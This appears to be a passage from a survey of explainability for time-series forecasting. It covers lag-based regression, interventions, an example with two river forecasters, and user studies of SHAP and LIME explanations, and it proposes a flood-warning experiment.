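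The advantage over a lag profile is that the analyst has to state the assumptions. The control variables show which other causes the model accounts for, and each β comes with a margin of error. The estimates are causal only if the controls cover everything that affects both x and y. When neighbouring lags carry similar information, the individual β's are uncertain, although their sum is often easier to estimate.

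In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an input and measure what follows. Engineers can't control when a storm occurs, but they can release water from a dam and time the rise downstream. This shows how fast water travels along the river, though not how long rain stays in the soil. Because the engineers choose when to release the water, a hidden cause is unlikely to explain the rise.

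Interventions also resolve the apparent conflict between the two river forecasters. One extra unit of rain today raises the level by 0.2 tomorrow, 0.16 the day after and 0.128 the day after that. These numbers are the rain-only forecaster's weights, and the forecaster with a gauge produces the same numbers if it forecasts recursively. But if someone raises the rain at lag 3 in the input table and leaves yesterday's level unchanged, the gauge forecaster's prediction wrongly stays the same, because the altered table describes a river that received more rain without rising.

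Causal methods also assume a maximum lag, the longest delay they allow. *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies* (2026) tests methods that trace an anomaly to its source in a system with delays. These methods generally ranked the true source among their top three candidates more often when the maximum lag was longer. The versions that ignored all history older than the maximum lag performed nearly as well as the others only when that lag was above ten steps. An analyst who underestimates the longest real delay can therefore blame the wrong part of the system even with a causal method.

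### Whether people decide better with temporal explanations

No study appears to have tested whether people make better decisions with a lag profile than with a plain feature ranking. The closest studies test whether people understand the model. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) explained a forecasting model with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. Each lagged value was a separate input, so the explanations named both the variable and its time. Participants understood the predictions much better with the explanations, and very slightly better with LIME than with SHAP. Some wanted bars or lines instead of dots for the SHAP values.

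*INSIGHTS* (2026) shows people selected examples of a model's predictions instead of scores. In its user study, students had to work out from such examples how a stock-price model behaved. The model only repeated the previous price with some added noise, so the right answer was that its predictions lagged the real price. Recognising this lag is a useful skill, but the students did not have to make any decisions based on the forecasts.

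Better understanding does not guarantee better decisions. In a field experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022) found evidence that explanations can let people's existing beliefs influence their decisions and give them unwarranted confidence in some options. The experiment was not about timing, but lag profiles could have the same effect. A flood manager who believes that only the latest storm matters would find support in the profile of a forecaster with a gauge, and might stop watching for wet soil.

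*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) has a design that would suit such a test. Each participant judged some of a classifier's alerts with only the model's confidence score and others with a SHAP explanation as well, and the experiment measured participants' mental effort and task performance. For floods, one group of managers could get forecasts alone, a second could also get a feature ranking, and a third a lag profile. Testing the groups on past events would show which issued better warnings.
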